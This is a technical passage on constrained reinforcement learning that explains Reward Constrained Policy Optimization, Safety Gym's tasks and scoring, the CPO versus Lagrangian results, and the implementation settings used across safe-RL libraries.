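RCPO updates its multiplier by the same rule as PPO-Lagrangian, but it has no cost critic. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward at every step and trains an ordinary actor-critic algorithm on the result. Tessler and colleagues chose this design to handle constraints that a critic cannot learn directly.

### Constraints that do not fit the Bellman equation

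A critic learns from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. The critic can therefore learn from short stretches of experience, using its prediction for the next state in place of the rewards from the rest of the episode.

The torque limit for the six simulated robots applies to the average over an episode, and an average doesn't follow this recursion. In a four-step episode with torques of 60%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the average is 22.5% from the first step on and 10% from the second step on. The first average is 1/4 of the first step's torque plus 3/4 of the second average. One step later, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. They depend on how many steps remain, while the Bellman equation uses the same $\gamma$ at every step.

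The probability of failure follows an undiscounted recursion, in which the chance of crashing from a state is the average of the chances from its possible next states. A critic with $\gamma = 0.99$ learns a discounted value instead. It should predict 0.90 for a crash that is certain to happen in 10 steps and 0.61 for one that is certain to happen in 50.

Tessler and colleagues use the term "general constraints" for limits on any function of an episode's per-step costs. The direct way to handle them is Monte Carlo estimation, which involves running whole episodes, computing the constraint value for each, and weighting the gradient for each action by the return minus $\lambda$ times that value. This works without a critic, but it needs complete episodes and the estimates are noisy. It also doesn't work with Q-learning algorithms such as DQN, which learn action values and have no separate policy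 to differentiate.

### Training on the penalised reward

RCPO uses the cost in two ways. For training the policy and the critic, it replaces the constraint with a discounted sum of per-step costs, which does follow the Bellman equation. With the penalised reward $\hat r_t = r_t - \lambda c_t$, the critic's target is

$$\hat V(\lambda, s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\,\Big|\,s_0 = s\Big] = V_R(s) - \lambda V_C(s).$$

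For updating $\lambda$, it measures the original constraint over whole episodes. The discounted cost only guides the policy toward lower cost, and $\lambda$ rises until the true constraint holds. The following version uses PPO, with $\alpha$ for the constraint's limit:

```
lam = 0
for each batch:
    run the policy; store obs, act, logp, r, c and v = critic(obs)
    C = mean over finished episodes of constraint(costs of the episode)
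        # the total, the average, or 1 if the robot crashed

    r_hat  = r - lam * c
    delta  = r_hat + gamma * v_next - v      # v_next = 0 after a real ending
    adv    = generalised advantage estimate from delta
    target = adv + v

    update the policy with PPO on standardised adv
    fit the critic to target
    lam = max(0, lam + eta * (C - alpha))
```

The order follows the paper's template, which updates $\lambda$ last. Because the batch stores rewards and costs separately, the program can instead update $\lambda$ before computing `r_hat`, which removes the one-batch delay. The template bootstraps from the value of the current state, $s_t$, which looks like a misprint because the proof uses the next state.

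RCPO requires only a small change to existing PPO code. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds it to the PPO of Stable-Baselines3 by storing the costs and subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost in the residual. The post's line for updating the multiplier should be checked before reuse. According to the comment above it, the line subtracts the limit $\alpha$ from the measured constraint, but the code subtracts a variable called `constraint_lambda`, the name the post uses elsewhere for the multiplier. If that variable held the multiplier, $\lambda$ would settle at the measured constraint value, which is torque in this example, and the limit would have no effect.

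With accurate critics, RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian compute the same advantages if reward and cost share a discount and a smoothing parameter, because the residuals and the sum over them are linear. In step 3 of the five steps worked by hand earlier, with $\lambda = 0.5$, an accurate single critic predicts $4 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 3.6$ for the current state and $5 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 4.8$ for the next one. The residual is $0.6 - 0.5 + 0.9 \times 4.8 - 3.6 = 0.82$. The two-critic version also gives $1.1 - 0.5 \times 0.56 = 0.82$. With the discount and smoothing parameter shared, any difference in training comes from how well the critics learn and from whether the code divides the advantages by $1+\lambda$ or standardises them.

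Tessler and colleagues also describe RCPO as reward agnostic, meaning that it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. Scaling up the reward doesn't change the solution, but it slows convergence because $\lambda$ must reach a larger value, which takes longer at the same learning rate.

### The three learning speeds and the convergence theorem

The convergence proof requires the critic to have the largest learning rate, the policy a smaller one and the multiplier the smallest. Because the policy and $\lambda$ barely change between critic updates, the critic converges to the right values for them. The policy then improves using this converged critic and a nearly constant $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ responds to a policy that has finished adapting to the current penalty.

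The learning rates also have to shrink over time. Each rate's sum over all updates must be infinite, so that the parameters can travel any distance, and the sum of its squares must be finite, so that the noise dies out. The ratio of a slower rate to a faster one has to approach zero. For example, if $k$ is the update number, rates of $k^{-0.6}$ for the critic, $k^{-0.8}$ for the policy and $k^{-1}$ for the multiplier meet these conditions. After 1,000 updates each rate is about 4 times the next slower one, and after a million about 16 times.

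Under these conditions, Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges with probability 1 to a policy that satisfies the constraint. The key assumption is that every local minimum of the discounted penalty also satisfies the true constraint. If the policy kept violating the constraint, $\lambda$ would grow without limit, the reward would stop mattering, and the policy would settle at one of these minima. The theorem doesn't guarantee the best reward among the policies that satisfy the constraint, or safety during training.

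The assumption is plausible for the torque limit, because a policy that applies no torque minimises both the average torque and its discounted sum. Tessler and colleagues argue that the guarantee holds if gradient descent can reach such a policy from any starting point.

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization also describes what happens when the assumptions fail. If the constraint has local minima that violate the limit, training still converges, but possibly to an infeasible policy. The constraint then acts as an ordinary penalty whose weight is at most the cap on $\lambda$. If all the constraint's local minima satisfy the limit but some minima of the discounted penalty do not, minimizing the discounted penalty may produce an infeasible policy. In that case, the paper suggests going back to Monte Carlo estimates of the original constraint, which are noisier and need more data.

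To construct the second failure, suppose a robot's first action commits it to one of two routes. Route A has 30 unsafe steps, all after step 900. Route B has 5 unsafe steps, all at the start. With a budget of 25, only route B is feasible, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the discounted cost is 0.003 for route A and 4.9 for route B. When the robot takes route A, $\lambda$ rises because the route is over budget, but the higher penalty favors route A even more, so no value of $\lambda$ fixes the problem.

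*A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) handles a non-recursive constraint differently. It limits the expected amount by which the return falls short of a target. With rewards of 2 and −1 and a target of zero, the return of 1 has no shortfall, but the per-step shortfalls of 0 and 1 add up to 1. This sum is never smaller than the true shortfall, and it follows a Bellman equation, so a critic can learn it. A policy that keeps this upper bound under the limit also satisfies the original constraint, though the bound may be stricter than necessary.

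The experiments in the RCPO paper didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The critic's learning rate was lower than the policy's, the reverse of the theorem's order, both for the robots (0.00015 and 0.0003) and in the Mars rover experiment described below (0.0005 and 0.001). The multiplier's learning rate for the robots was multiplied by $1 - 10^{-9}$ at each update, so it fell by only 0.1% over a million updates. The theorem is a reason to expect the method to work, but it doesn't explain the published results.

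### The same mismatch in PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian have the same split, since they compute advantages from discounted costs but update the multiplier using undiscounted totals. SafePO works this way, and *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes the split in the implementations it studies.

At a discount of 0.99, an episode's total cost is ten times its discounted cost only when costs are steady, such as 0.025 per step. The next table shows the discounted cost, measured from the first step, of three episodes with the same total cost.

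| When the 25 unsafe steps happen | Total cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 |
| Spread evenly over 1,000 steps | 25 | 2.5 |
| Last 25 steps | 25 | 0.001 |

No single factor converts a budget on total episode cost into a budget on discounted cost, because the conversion depends on when the costs occur. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) has to make this conversion because its policy update compares a critic's cost estimate with a threshold. RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian avoid it because they update $\lambda$ from the measured totals. For them, the mismatch between total and discounted cost affects only how they attribute cost to actions.

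This does little harm when costs are spread evenly, but it matters when an early decision causes a late cost, as with routes A and B. Most implementations weight step 900 of an episode as heavily as step 1 in the policy update, so the robot can still learn to brake before a hazard it meets late. But costs 900 steps later barely affect how the update changes the choice of route at step 1. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) argues more generally that discounted costs favour policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. Its algorithm constrains the long-run average cost instead, although average-cost problems are harder to learn than discounted ones.

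A simpler option is to discount costs less. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the steady cost of 0.025 has a discounted sum of 15.8, and a cost 500 steps ahead keeps 61% of its weight, compared with 0.7% at 0.99. However, the critic's target becomes noisier. With two critics, a developer can raise the discount for costs only, but RCPO's single critic has one recursion, so it must use the same discount for rewards and costs.

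### The Mars rover and the six robots

Tessler and colleagues first tested RCPO on a grid with a simulated Mars rover. The rover starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. It moves in the chosen direction 95% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each step reduces its reward by 0.01, and hitting a rock ends the episode. Shorter paths pass more rocks, so the rover has to trade speed against risk. The constraint limits the probability of a crash to 1% in one experiment and 50% in the other.

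Reward Constrained Policy Optimization trains RCPO with A2C (advantage actor-critic), an on-policy algorithm simpler than PPO, and compares it with direct Monte Carlo optimisation of the Lagrangian. RCPO learned faster and varied less at both limits. The comparison shows the benefit of having a critic, but not whether one critic is better than two, because the Monte Carlo baseline had none. Starting $\lambda$ at 0.6 to shorten training also gave RCPO a small head start from prior knowledge of the task.

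The second experiment is the torque test from the first section, run with PPO in the MuJoCo physics simulator for one million steps per robot. The table compares RCPO with unpenalised PPO and with the best fixed penalty, out of 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, that met the 25% limit.

| Robot | No penalty: torque, reward | Best fixed penalty within the limit | RCPO: torque, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
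| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26%, 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | none | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313.1 | 16.6%, 1,012.2 | 15.2%, 1,031.5 |

RCPO stayed within the limit on three robots and exceeded it on the other three, by 0.2 points on Walker2d, 1 point on Hopper and 1.7 points on HalfCheetah. Tessler and colleagues count these results as feasible or nearly feasible. They report that on every robot except Walker2d, RCPO beat the fixed penalties that satisfied the constraint. On Hopper, they say it isn't clear whether RCPO or the fixed penalty of 0.1 was better, since RCPO got more reward but exceeded the limit.

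RCPO's result on Walker2d is worse than this exception suggests. PPO with no penalty already met the limit there, and its reward was more than five times RCPO's. A Lagrangian method should match the unconstrained agent when the constraint isn't binding. RCPO may have fallen short because torque exceeded the limit early in training, which raised $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ then came down too slowly. The problem was milder on Ant, where RCPO ended at 15.2% torque when the limit allowed 25%, and its reward was only about 2% higher than with the fixed penalty of 0.1.

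The clearest successes are Swimmer and HalfCheetah, where the fixed penalties that met the limit lost most of the reward, although a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

The published learning rate for $\lambda$ on the robots, 0.0000005, also needs care. On HalfCheetah, the violation without a penalty was about 0.13, if torque is measured as a fraction. Even one update per environment step would raise $\lambda$ by only about 0.065 over the whole run, and one update per batch of 2,048 steps would raise it by about 0.00003. A fixed penalty of 0.00001 left HalfCheetah at 40.8% torque, so a PPO implementation that copied the published rate and updated $\lambda$ once per batch would be nearly unconstrained.

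The ICLR Blogposts reproduction trained HalfCheetah for a million steps and reported results comparable to the original, but it needed larger multipliers. A fixed penalty of 1.0 still left the torque at 39%, whereas a penalty of 0.1 had cut it to 13.9% in the original. The post therefore set the multiplier's learning rate above the policy's, although the theory has the multiplier learn more slowly, and still got coherent results. It suggests that PPO's clipping slowed the policy's response to the penalty. The reproduction covers only one robot, but a fast multiplier often works in practice for PPO-Lagrangian too.

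### One critic or two

With a single critic, there is one fewer network to train and one fewer learning rate to tune. The approach also works with any algorithm that has a critic, because it only requires modifying the reward.

The main drawback of a single critic is that it goes out of date whenever $\lambda$ changes, because its target shifts by the change in $\lambda$ times the discounted future cost. For a robot with 60 unsafe steps spread evenly over each episode, that cost is about 6. An Adam step of 0.035 on $\lambda$ then shifts the target by 0.2, and a plain gradient step of 0.35 shifts it by 2.1. The first update of the proportional controller from the last section, which set $\lambda$ to 1.05, shifts it by 6.3. A single critic therefore suits a multiplier that changes slowly, and a fast controller is a good reason to use two.

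After $\lambda$ changes, the advantages are wrong until the critic has caught up. Suppose $\lambda$ jumps from 0.5 to 2 in the example with five steps. The correct advantage of step 3, before any division by $1+\lambda$, is 0.23, but a single critic still fitted to $\lambda = 0.5$ gives −0.72. Part of this error is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels on average, but the rest does not. With a discount of 0.99 and smoothing of 0.95, the estimate relies on measured costs for roughly the next 17 steps and increasingly on the critic after that. An outdated critic still values dangerous states at the old, lower penalty, so the policy responds late to a higher $\lambda$ when the danger is far away. With separate critics, the new multiplier applies to the whole estimate at once.

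The paper writes the critic as a function of both $\lambda$ and the state, but the robot networks it describes take only the state as input. Adding $\lambda$ as an input might help the critic adjust faster, although the critic would have been trained only on earlier values of $\lambda$.

A single critic is also harder to debug, because it makes no separate cost prediction to check and the cost is usually a small part of its target. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and a discounted cost of 2.5, the cost changes the target by only 0.75, while the target itself may be 10 or 20. The critic can therefore have a low loss even if its predictions barely reflect the cost.

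RCPO code that normalises rewards should subtract the cost first and rescale the result, so that $\lambda$ keeps its meaning.

### What runs under the name RCPO

Many later versions of RCPO differ from the original. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists RCPO among second-order methods, next to TRPO and the natural policy gradient, which takes TRPO's kind of step without the line search. Tessler and colleagues used A2C and PPO, which are first-order. The same page's example script groups RCPO with PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian as a plain Lagrangian method. OmniSafe's version is therefore probably a natural policy gradient with a learned multiplier and the library's usual two critics. If so, it differs from TRPO-Lagrangian in the policy step, and its scores are weak evidence about the single-critic design.

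Spooner and Savani took an earlier step in this direction in 2020, when they extended RCPO to natural gradients using two value estimators, one for the return and one for the risk. Under their conditions on the estimators, the policy update is the weights of the first minus $\lambda$ times the weights of the second.

*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) adapts RCPO to D4PG, an algorithm that learns from stored transitions, and keeps the single critic. This version stores rewards and costs separately and computes the penalised reward with the current $\lambda$ each time it reuses a transition, because stored penalised rewards would contain penalties from old values of $\lambda$. It updates $\lambda$ using a separate buffer of whole-episode costs. Calian and colleagues also point out that earlier constrained methods, including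 RCPO, fail to find a feasible policy in some domains because of approximation errors, noise or limits that no policy can meet.

Other papers treat RCPO as a framework that works with any policy update. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) runs it on Safety Gym with PPO, TRPO and its own variant of PPO's objective. It sets each cost target to half the cost of an agent trained without the constraint, so its results aren't comparable with scores at a budget of 25. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) calls RCPO algorithm-agnostic. *Design Optimization of Nuclear Fusion Reactor through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stays closer to the original, optimising the penalised objective with PPO and updating the multiplier more slowly.

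To compare with a published RCPO score, a reader needs to know which policy update the implementation used, how many critics it had and which cost it used to update the multiplier.

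## What the Safety Gym experiments measured and found

Before 2019, researchers working on constrained methods had no shared tasks or scoring method. Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on a rover grid and on robots with a torque limit. Achiam and colleagues tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) on robots that ran in circles or collected apples, and compared methods by their learning curves. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym as a common test. They ran five algorithms on it and released the code with the tasks, so other researchers could use PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian as baselines without writing their own implementations.

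### Eighteen tasks and five algorithms

Safety Gym has three robots. Point is the small robot from the earlier examples. Car has two wheels with separate motors and has to coordinate them even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk before it can do any of the tasks. Each robot has three tasks, and each task has two levels with unsafe objects, which makes 18 constrained environments. A name such as CarGoal1 gives the robot, the task and the level.

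| Task | What earns reward | What costs at level 1 | What costs at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a goal circle, which then moves | Hazards | More hazards, and fragile vases |
| Button | Pressing the highlighted button | Hazards, moving objects, wrong buttons | More hazards and moving objects, wrong buttons |
| Push | Pushing a box into a goal circle | Hazards | More hazards, and fixed pillars |

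The cost of a step is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, even if it touches two forbidden objects at once. Nine further tasks, at level 0, have no unsafe objects and test whether an agent can learn the task at all.

Ordinary PPO and TRPO received no information about cost. Their results show how much reward an agent gets when it ignores safety, and whether the tasks are so easy that any competent agent is safe anyway. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO had a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Agents trained for 10 million steps with the Point and Car robots and 100 million with Doggo, using three random seeds per task. Ray and colleagues hand-tuned the settings for each class of algorithm.

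Running one algorithm on all 18 tasks takes about 2.2 billion steps, and the Doggo tasks account for five sixths of them. For groups with less compute, Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six tasks they call SG6: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1.

### How the agents were scored

Ray and colleagues track the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate. The cost rate is the total cost over all of training, including the dangerous early part, divided by the number of steps. With a cost budget of 25 per episode and 1,000 steps per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average cost of a training episode was exactly the budget.

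Ray, Achiam and Amodei measured safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps. They considered counting only the cost above the budget, but decided against it because every unsafe step carries risk, whatever the limit. Dividing by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths comparable, although high costs early in training have less effect on the cost rate of a very long run. Researchers still use the measure, and *Sharpness-Aware Policy Optimization*, or *SHAPO* (2026), includes it among its Safety Gym results.

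An agent that ends training over the budget ranks below every agent that ends within it, whatever their returns. If two agents end within the budget after equally long training, one ranks above the other only if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the remaining measure. For the robot with three routes, the wide detour therefore ranks above the straight route, even though the straight route earns three times as much. The rule is harsh near the limit because, read literally, it ranks an agent with a cost of 26 and a high return below one with a cost of 24 and no return.

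To average over tasks with different scales, Ray and colleagues divide each score by that of unconstrained PPO on the same task:

$$\bar J_R = \frac{J_R}{J_R^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar M = \frac{\max(0,\, J_C - d)}{J_C^{\text{PPO}} - d}, \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{\rho}{\rho^{\text{PPO}}}.$$

Here $\bar J_R$ is the normalised return, $\bar M$ the normalised violation and $\bar\rho$ the normalised cost rate. The denominator of $\bar M$ has a small positive minimum to prevent division by zero. With a cost limit of 25, if PPO has a return of 24 and a cost of 60, an agent with a return of 18 and a cost of 30 has a normalised return of 0.75 and a normalised violation of 5/35, or 0.14.

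The violation cannot go below zero, so a method that is on budget on average can still get a small positive score. Three seeds with costs of 20, 25 and 30 have a mean cost of 25, which meets the budget, but their average violation in this example is 0.05. Ray and colleagues therefore ask for an average violation within noise of zero.

The normalised cost rate ranks methods, but it does not show whether training stayed within the budget. A score of 0.25 means a cost rate of 0.025, which is the target, if PPO's cost rate was 0.1, but 0.05, twice the target, if PPO's was 0.2.

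The cost rate also treats all unsafe steps alike. A robot that sits in one hazard for 25 steps has the same cost as one that clips 25 hazards for one step each. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the long stay is more harmful. They also argue that it teaches the agent less, because steps at the edge of a hazard help the critic learn where the danger begins. Their alternative measure takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, divides it by the episode's length, takes the highest value in each batch, and averages over batches. In 1,000-step episodes, the robot that sits in one hazard scores 0.025 and the one that clips 25 scores 0.001. A robot that clipped hazards 400 separate times would also score 0.001, so the measure is more useful alongside the cost rate than as a replacement for it.

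### Scores on the 18 tasks

The table gives the scores at the end of training, averaged over all 18 tasks and three seeds.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

Both Lagrangian agents ended close to the cost limit. CPO's return was more than twice that of either, but it ranks below both because its excess cost was 59% of unconstrained PPO's.

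Neither Lagrangian agent beats the other under the ranking rule, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had a slightly lower cost rate. The tables don't show the spread between seeds, and with three seeds per task, a difference of 0.02 in cost rate could easily be noise.

TRPO-Lagrangian's return of 0.331 is relative to that of unconstrained PPO, which gets part of its return by driving through hazards. A safe agent cannot do that, so TRPO-Lagrangian may have earned more than a third of what a safe agent could earn. Nobody knows the best return within the budget on these tasks, so the scores can be used to rank methods but not to tell how much they could still improve.

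The averages also hide large differences between groups of tasks:

| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian return | CPO return | CPO violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.354 | 0.509 | 0.946 | 0.757 |
| Level 2 | 0.126 | 0.153 | 0.621 | 0.428 |
| Point | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 | 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 | 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

In all five groups, the Lagrangian agents' violations stayed between 0.004 and 0.054. Their returns fell by about two thirds from level 1 to level 2, where unsafe objects are much denser. CPO's smaller violation at level 2 doesn't mean it was safer there. Unconstrained PPO incurs far more cost on the denser layouts, so the same number of excess unsafe steps gives a lower normalised score.

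TRPO-Lagrangian's lead with the Point robot comes largely from TRPO itself. Unconstrained TRPO scored 1.436 on those tasks, so TRPO-Lagrangian kept 39% of TRPO's return, while PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% of PPO's.

TRPO-Lagrangian scores 0.565 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.38 on the six recommended tasks (SG6), much higher than their scores on all 18. Four of the six use the Point robot, only one uses Doggo, and only one is at level 2. A new method's SG6 average should therefore never be compared with a baseline's average over all 18.

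### Why Doggo's low cost is not a success

With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian had violations of 0.021 and 0.019, about as good as with the other robots, but they earned almost no reward. Unconstrained PPO and TRPO both learned to walk and scored well, so the body was not too hard for these algorithms to control. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained agents struggled to learn safe walking, and leave the problem to future work.

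The experiments did not test why Doggo hardly moves under the constraint. One likely explanation is that when it starts to walk, it runs into objects, the multiplier rises, and the penalty for moving soon outweighs the small reward for progress. Standing still satisfies the constraint, so Doggo has little reason to try walking again until the multiplier falls.

Stooke and colleagues later got good returns from Lagrangian PPO agents on a Doggo button task, but with a cost limit of 200 instead of 25. A limit of 25 may be very tight for a robot that walks clumsily. The result is a good reason to read the return and the violation together, because an agent can easily keep its violation near zero by doing nothing.

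### How the result reversed an earlier one

CPO's poor performance was a surprise, because the 2017 work that introduced it, led by Joshua Achiam, had found it better at enforcing constraints than a Lagrangian baseline. OpenAI announced that the new result overturned the old one.

The 2017 comparison used two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost for touching bombs. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid on Circle, and the point mass and ant on Gather. They ran five seeds for each point-mass task and ten for each of the others.

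Their baseline, which they call primal-dual optimisation, is essentially TRPO-Lagrangian. They tried multiplier learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 and used 0.01 because it worked better. Since this was the highest rate they tested, an even higher one might have done better.

CPO held the cost close to the limit throughout training in every environment. The baseline usually ended up within the limit, but it overshot and undershot during training. On the ant's Circle task, its cost was about right until the ant learned to run, around iteration 350, and then spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but greatly reduced its return.

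The 2019 results showed the opposite, both during training and at the end of it. CPO's cost rate was 0.646, against 0.245 and 0.265 for the Lagrangian agents. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks researchers had previously used to test CPO.

The errors come from the way CPO predicts the cost of a policy it has not yet run. At each update it requires

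$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d,$$

where the expectation takes states from the old policy $\pi_k$ and actions from the new one. The left side is the measured cost plus a predicted change. If no allowed step satisfies the inequality, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, adds that CPO did keep this predicted cost within the limit in the Safety Gym runs. The prediction itself must then have been wrong.

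Lagrangian methods use the same kind of cost advantages, but errors in their size do less harm. Suppose the true cost of each new policy is always 10 higher than CPO predicts. CPO targets a cost of 25 and gets 35. The next update targets a reduction of 10 from the measured 35, and the cost is 35 again. The error persists because CPO computes its penalty from scratch at every update. A learned multiplier with $\eta = 0.01$ would rise by 0.1 after every batch at 35 and keep rising until the cost came down. A Lagrangian method, unlike CPO, can therefore correct the cost even when the predicted change has the right direction but the wrong size. Ray and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results.

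Other differences between the two experiments may have contributed. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues smoothed the cost with a learned failure predictor on every task except Gather with the point mass, and the 2019 experiments left the predictor out. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CPO without the smoothing was still nearly within the limit in 2017. The strip in Circle also never moves, while Safety Gym rearranges its hazards in every episode.

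The largest open question is how well each algorithm was tuned. Ray and colleagues warn that their hand-tuned settings do not show the best each algorithm class can do, and they do not say how much effort they spent tuning each one. Achiam, a coauthor, had invented CPO, so it seems very unlikely that they neglected it deliberately, but CPO may still have needed different settings on the new tasks.

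The obvious remedy for a method that predictably overshoots its cost target is to lower the target. If CPO had aimed for a cost of 10 or 15 and ended at 25, its return could have been compared fairly with that of the Lagrangian agents. The published scores include no such run, so they show that CPO, as configured, did not meet the budget, but not which method gets a higher return at the same cost.

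Achiam's thesis describes how newer exploration-bonus methods lost their apparent lead when Taïga and colleagues reran them with more equal tuning, and suggests that tuning explains most such differences.

Later comparisons with CPO are mixed. In *KFCPO* (2025), CPO earned the most reward but exceeded its safety limit. In *SB-TRPO*, it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian but usually earned less reward. In *SteinGate* (2026), both CPO and the Lagrangian methods ran near or above the limit.

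### The argument for keeping costs separate

Ray and colleagues also argued that researchers should state safety requirements as constraints. They reasoned that engineers make a system safe by identifying the conditions that lead to harm and keeping the system away from them, and that a cost function with a budget has the same form. It also lets the reward describe just the task, and the designer doesn't have to guess a fixed penalty.

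Ray and colleagues reject two alternative definitions of safety. The first is based on reward alone, for instance by limiting how much the return varies. They think this confuses how well the agent does its task with how much harm it causes. Under the second, an agent is safe if it can always undo what it has done. This is sometimes a good rule for robots, but it also forbids useful actions that can't be undone.

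Critics object that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. Designers often write reward functions that seem right but produce bad behaviour, and they can make the same mistakes with cost functions. If a designer forgets to penalise running over a vase, a constrained robot can run over vases and still stay within its cost limit. The objection matters most to researchers who want to replace handwritten specifications with learning what people want from human feedback.

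Ray and colleagues reply that the two approaches are compatible, because methods that learn a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function. They conjecture that separating reward from cost makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer to new tasks. For example, a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but the requirement not to hit a human applies to both.

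The objection still holds despite this reply, because an agent with a wrong cost function is still unsafe. With a constraint, the designer no longer has to specify the exchange rate between reward and harm, but still has to define harm.

The experiments cannot settle the conjecture about learning and transfer either. In Safety Gym, the simulator supplies the cost, which is correct by definition. Ray and colleagues propose two experiments that would come closer to settling it. One would train an agent on one task and move it to another task with the same safety rules, and the other would keep the task and change the rules.

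In his 2021 thesis, Achiam is more cautious about what Safety Gym can establish. He describes it as useful for checking whether a learning method is well designed and well implemented, but not whether a system is safe to deploy, because the benchmark's hazards only crudely represent real ones. He still defends explicit safety requirements and criticises AI safety researchers who dismiss them because good specifications are hard to write. But he thinks they need far more than an algorithm can provide. He argues that even the best constrained learning method will not make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless someone has first assembled correct medical data and a way to test the answers.

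## Choosing settings and checking an implementation against published scores

A faulty PPO-Lagrangian implementation often runs without errors and still learns something, so the usual test is to compare its scores with published ones. The comparison is valid only if the settings match, and the common codebases use different settings.

### Settings in four codebases

The table covers the 2019 experiments, which used OpenAI's starter code, and three later libraries. For OmniSafe, the network and batch sizes come from its documentation, and the discount, smoothing, learning rates and initial λ come from the runs of Spoor and colleagues. The batch size for SafePO (Safe Policy Optimization) comes from its README.

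| Setting | 2019 experiments | SafePO | OmniSafe | FSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer size | 256 | 64 (256 for Doggo and Ant) | 64 | 128 |
| Steps per batch | 30,000 (Doggo 60,000) | 20,000 | 20,000 | whole episodes |
| Discount | not in the paper | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Smoothing, λ_GAE | not in the paper | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Policy learning rate | not in the paper | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
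| Critic learning rate | not in the paper | 0.0003 with PPO, 0.001 with TRPO | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Initial λ | not in the paper | 0.001 | 1 | none, PID control |
| Learning rate of λ | not in the paper | 0.035 | 0.035 | PID gains 0.05, 0.0005, 0.1 |
| Normalisation | none | observations | a switch each for observations, rewards and costs | rewards off |
| Episodes in the cost average | 30 | about 20 | moving window | one batch |
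| Cost budget | 25 | 25 | 25 | 10 |

Ray and colleagues omit so many values that anyone who wants to match their scores has to read the starter code. The "none" under normalisation in their column comes from SourcePulse's summary of that code.

Of the differences between implementations, normalisation has the most direct evidence. SafePO's developers found that only observation normalisation helped consistently. Reward normalisation fell short most clearly on the Hopper and Walker2d velocity tasks, where a robot has to run forward without exceeding a speed limit. FSRL also leaves reward normalisation off, and according to a comment in its code, reward normalisation can reduce final performance. A new implementation should therefore start with observation normalisation on and reward normalisation off.

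The multiplier's initial value and learning rate also change results. According to OmniSafe's documentation, large values can leave the agent with a low reward, and small ones can leave it over the budget. With SafePO's settings, $\lambda$ needs at least about 29 updates, or 580,000 steps, to reach 1. Until then, the agent learns with a weaker penalty than one whose multiplier starts at 1. Spoor and colleagues also rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so their $\lambda$ values can't be compared directly with SafePO's.

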